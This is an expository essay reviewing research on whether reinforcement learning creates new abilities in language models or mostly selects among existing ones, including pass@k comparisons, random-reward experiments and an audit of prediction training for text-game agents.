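If reward only makes a pretrained model's existing answers more frequent, then its abilities came from prediction and the goal selects among them. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 92%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@256 falls to 50%, so the model is more reliable on average but can solve fewer problems.

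In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions trained further on reward, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained versions solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but with many attempts the originals caught up and usually overtook them. In one comparison, with 1,024 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, the original solved every problem the reward-trained version solved and four more.

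Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, because the answers to these problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues inspected some of the hardest cases by hand and found valid reasoning in most. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another model judged its reasoning correct, the versions trained on reward stayed ahead on recent competition problems even with many attempts.

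*Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao and colleagues, 2025) further supports selection. Training a mathematics model from the Qwen family on correct rewards raised its score on a standard test by 29.1 points, while training it on random rewards raised the score by 21.4. The model more often reasoned by writing out computer code, which it already did before this training and which was associated with correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) suspected that the Qwen model had seen the test, because it could complete the exact text of more than half the problems when given the first 60% of each. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped.

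The main evidence that reward can add abilities comes from longer training and from tasks that combine skills. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. However, the starting model had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so it was not a pure predictor.

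Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model several made-up operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. Its success rate with three in a row, which it had never practised, rose to about 30%. Neither rewarding it only for single operations nor training it to imitate correct two-step solutions had this effect. The model knew the individual operations but could rarely combine them until it was rewarded for doing so.

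The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in principle any answer is already "present" in it, but nobody can use an ability that would take a billion attempts to appear. The effects of further training depend on what the model learned by prediction. The evidence suggests that short training on familiar problems mostly selects among abilities the model already has, while longer training and problems that require combining abilities in new ways can produce new ones.

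### An audit of prediction training

Developers have also trained language models after pretraining to predict what will follow from an action, in the hope that the models will then act better. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether the improvement comes from learning about the world.

They began with a Qwen model of 7 billion weights and 20,000 recorded steps from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and throwing it away. The model read what had happened so far and the action just taken, reasoned about it, and wrote down what it expected to observe next. It received a reward of 1 if its prediction was close enough in meaning to a target text and 0 if not. Training used GRPO, with three versions of the reward:

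- In the true condition, the target was the observation that really followed.
- In the mismatched condition, the target was a real observation that belonged to a different recorded step.
- In the coin-flip condition, there was no target, and every prediction got a reward of 1 or 0 at random.

None of the models received a reward for completing tasks. Che and colleagues then let them attempt each task 64 times. In one version of ALFWorld, the model could choose from a list of possible actions, and in the other it had to write the action itself. They repeated the experiment without a list in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of scientific tasks. A separate language model judged the accuracy of the predictions.

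| | Before training | True | Mismatched | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** | | | | |
| Correct predictions | 45.8% | 57.0% | 27.3% | 52.8% |
| Success in one attempt, with list | 11.5% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts, with list | 56.2% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Success in one attempt, no list | 0.02% | 9.0% | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| Success within 64 attempts, no list | 1.1% | 52.9% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
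| **ScienceWorld** | | | | |
| Correct predictions | 36.7% | 71.7% | 10.1% | 33.9% |
| Success in one attempt | 0.73% | 1.65% | 1.14% | 1.25% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 9.5% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

When the model had a list of actions, training on true targets raised its success in one attempt by 25.8 points. Mismatched targets produced 89% of that gain, although they made the model much worse at predicting, and coin flips produced 73%. Without a list, both controls did better than the true targets. In ScienceWorld, the true targets gave a very small gain in single attempts. The controls produced about half of that gain and solved more tasks within 64 attempts. A second training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the target, gave a similar result in ALFWorld.

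In the third benchmark, VisualWebArena, agents use websites by looking at screenshots. Che and colleagues ran only the coin-flip condition there. Tasks solved within 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80 out of 201, a relative gain of 14.3%. Random rewards can therefore help in this setting too, but we can't tell from this result how much true targets would have added.

All forms of training changed how the models behaved. Before training, 63% of the model's steps in ALFWorld with a list failed to produce a valid action, and it repeated itself in a quarter of its steps. GRPO training with any of the three rewards cut failed steps to between 14% and 20% and repetition to about 3% or less. The models also compared alternatives more often before acting. A model can improve in all these ways without accurately knowing what an action does.

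Why random rewards have such an effect is less clear, since on average they favour no answer over another. Che and colleagues gave every GRPO run a small bonus for varied output, which may have made the models try more alternatives, and none of their controls removed it. Their base model also comes from the family in which Shao and colleagues found random rewards effective. Che and colleagues' confidence intervals cover variation from the choice of tasks but not variation between training runs, which could matter a good deal when the rewards are random.

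The mismatched condition also contained some information about the environment. Its targets were still real ALFWorld observations, so they could teach the model what such observations usually look like. When Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards in this condition among the model's answers to the same question, prediction accuracy rose by 22 points and success in one attempt fell by 3. Shuffling the rewards for true targets lowered success by 9 points, so the link between a correct prediction and its reward mattered.

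Correct information about the world helped somewhat. With a list of actions, the single-attempt success rate of the model trained on true targets was 6.9 points higher than the coin-flip model's. The audit doesn't show whether pretraining on prediction is useful, because all the models started from the same pretrained network. But it undermines a common inference. When researchers train a model to predict and find that it both predicts and acts better, they often conclude that the better prediction caused the better action. Most of the improvement in action can come from the extra training itself.

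Accurate prediction may matter more when an agent already produces valid actions but misjudges their effects. Che and colleagues mention a controlled study of Rubik's cubes by Prakhar Gupta and colleagues (2025), in which training a model to predict the state of the cube made its internal representation more accurate. The more accurate the representation, the more the model gained from later training on reward. Every choice in that puzzle depends on the exact arrangement of the cube, so a solver needs nearly all of the information the model learns to predict.
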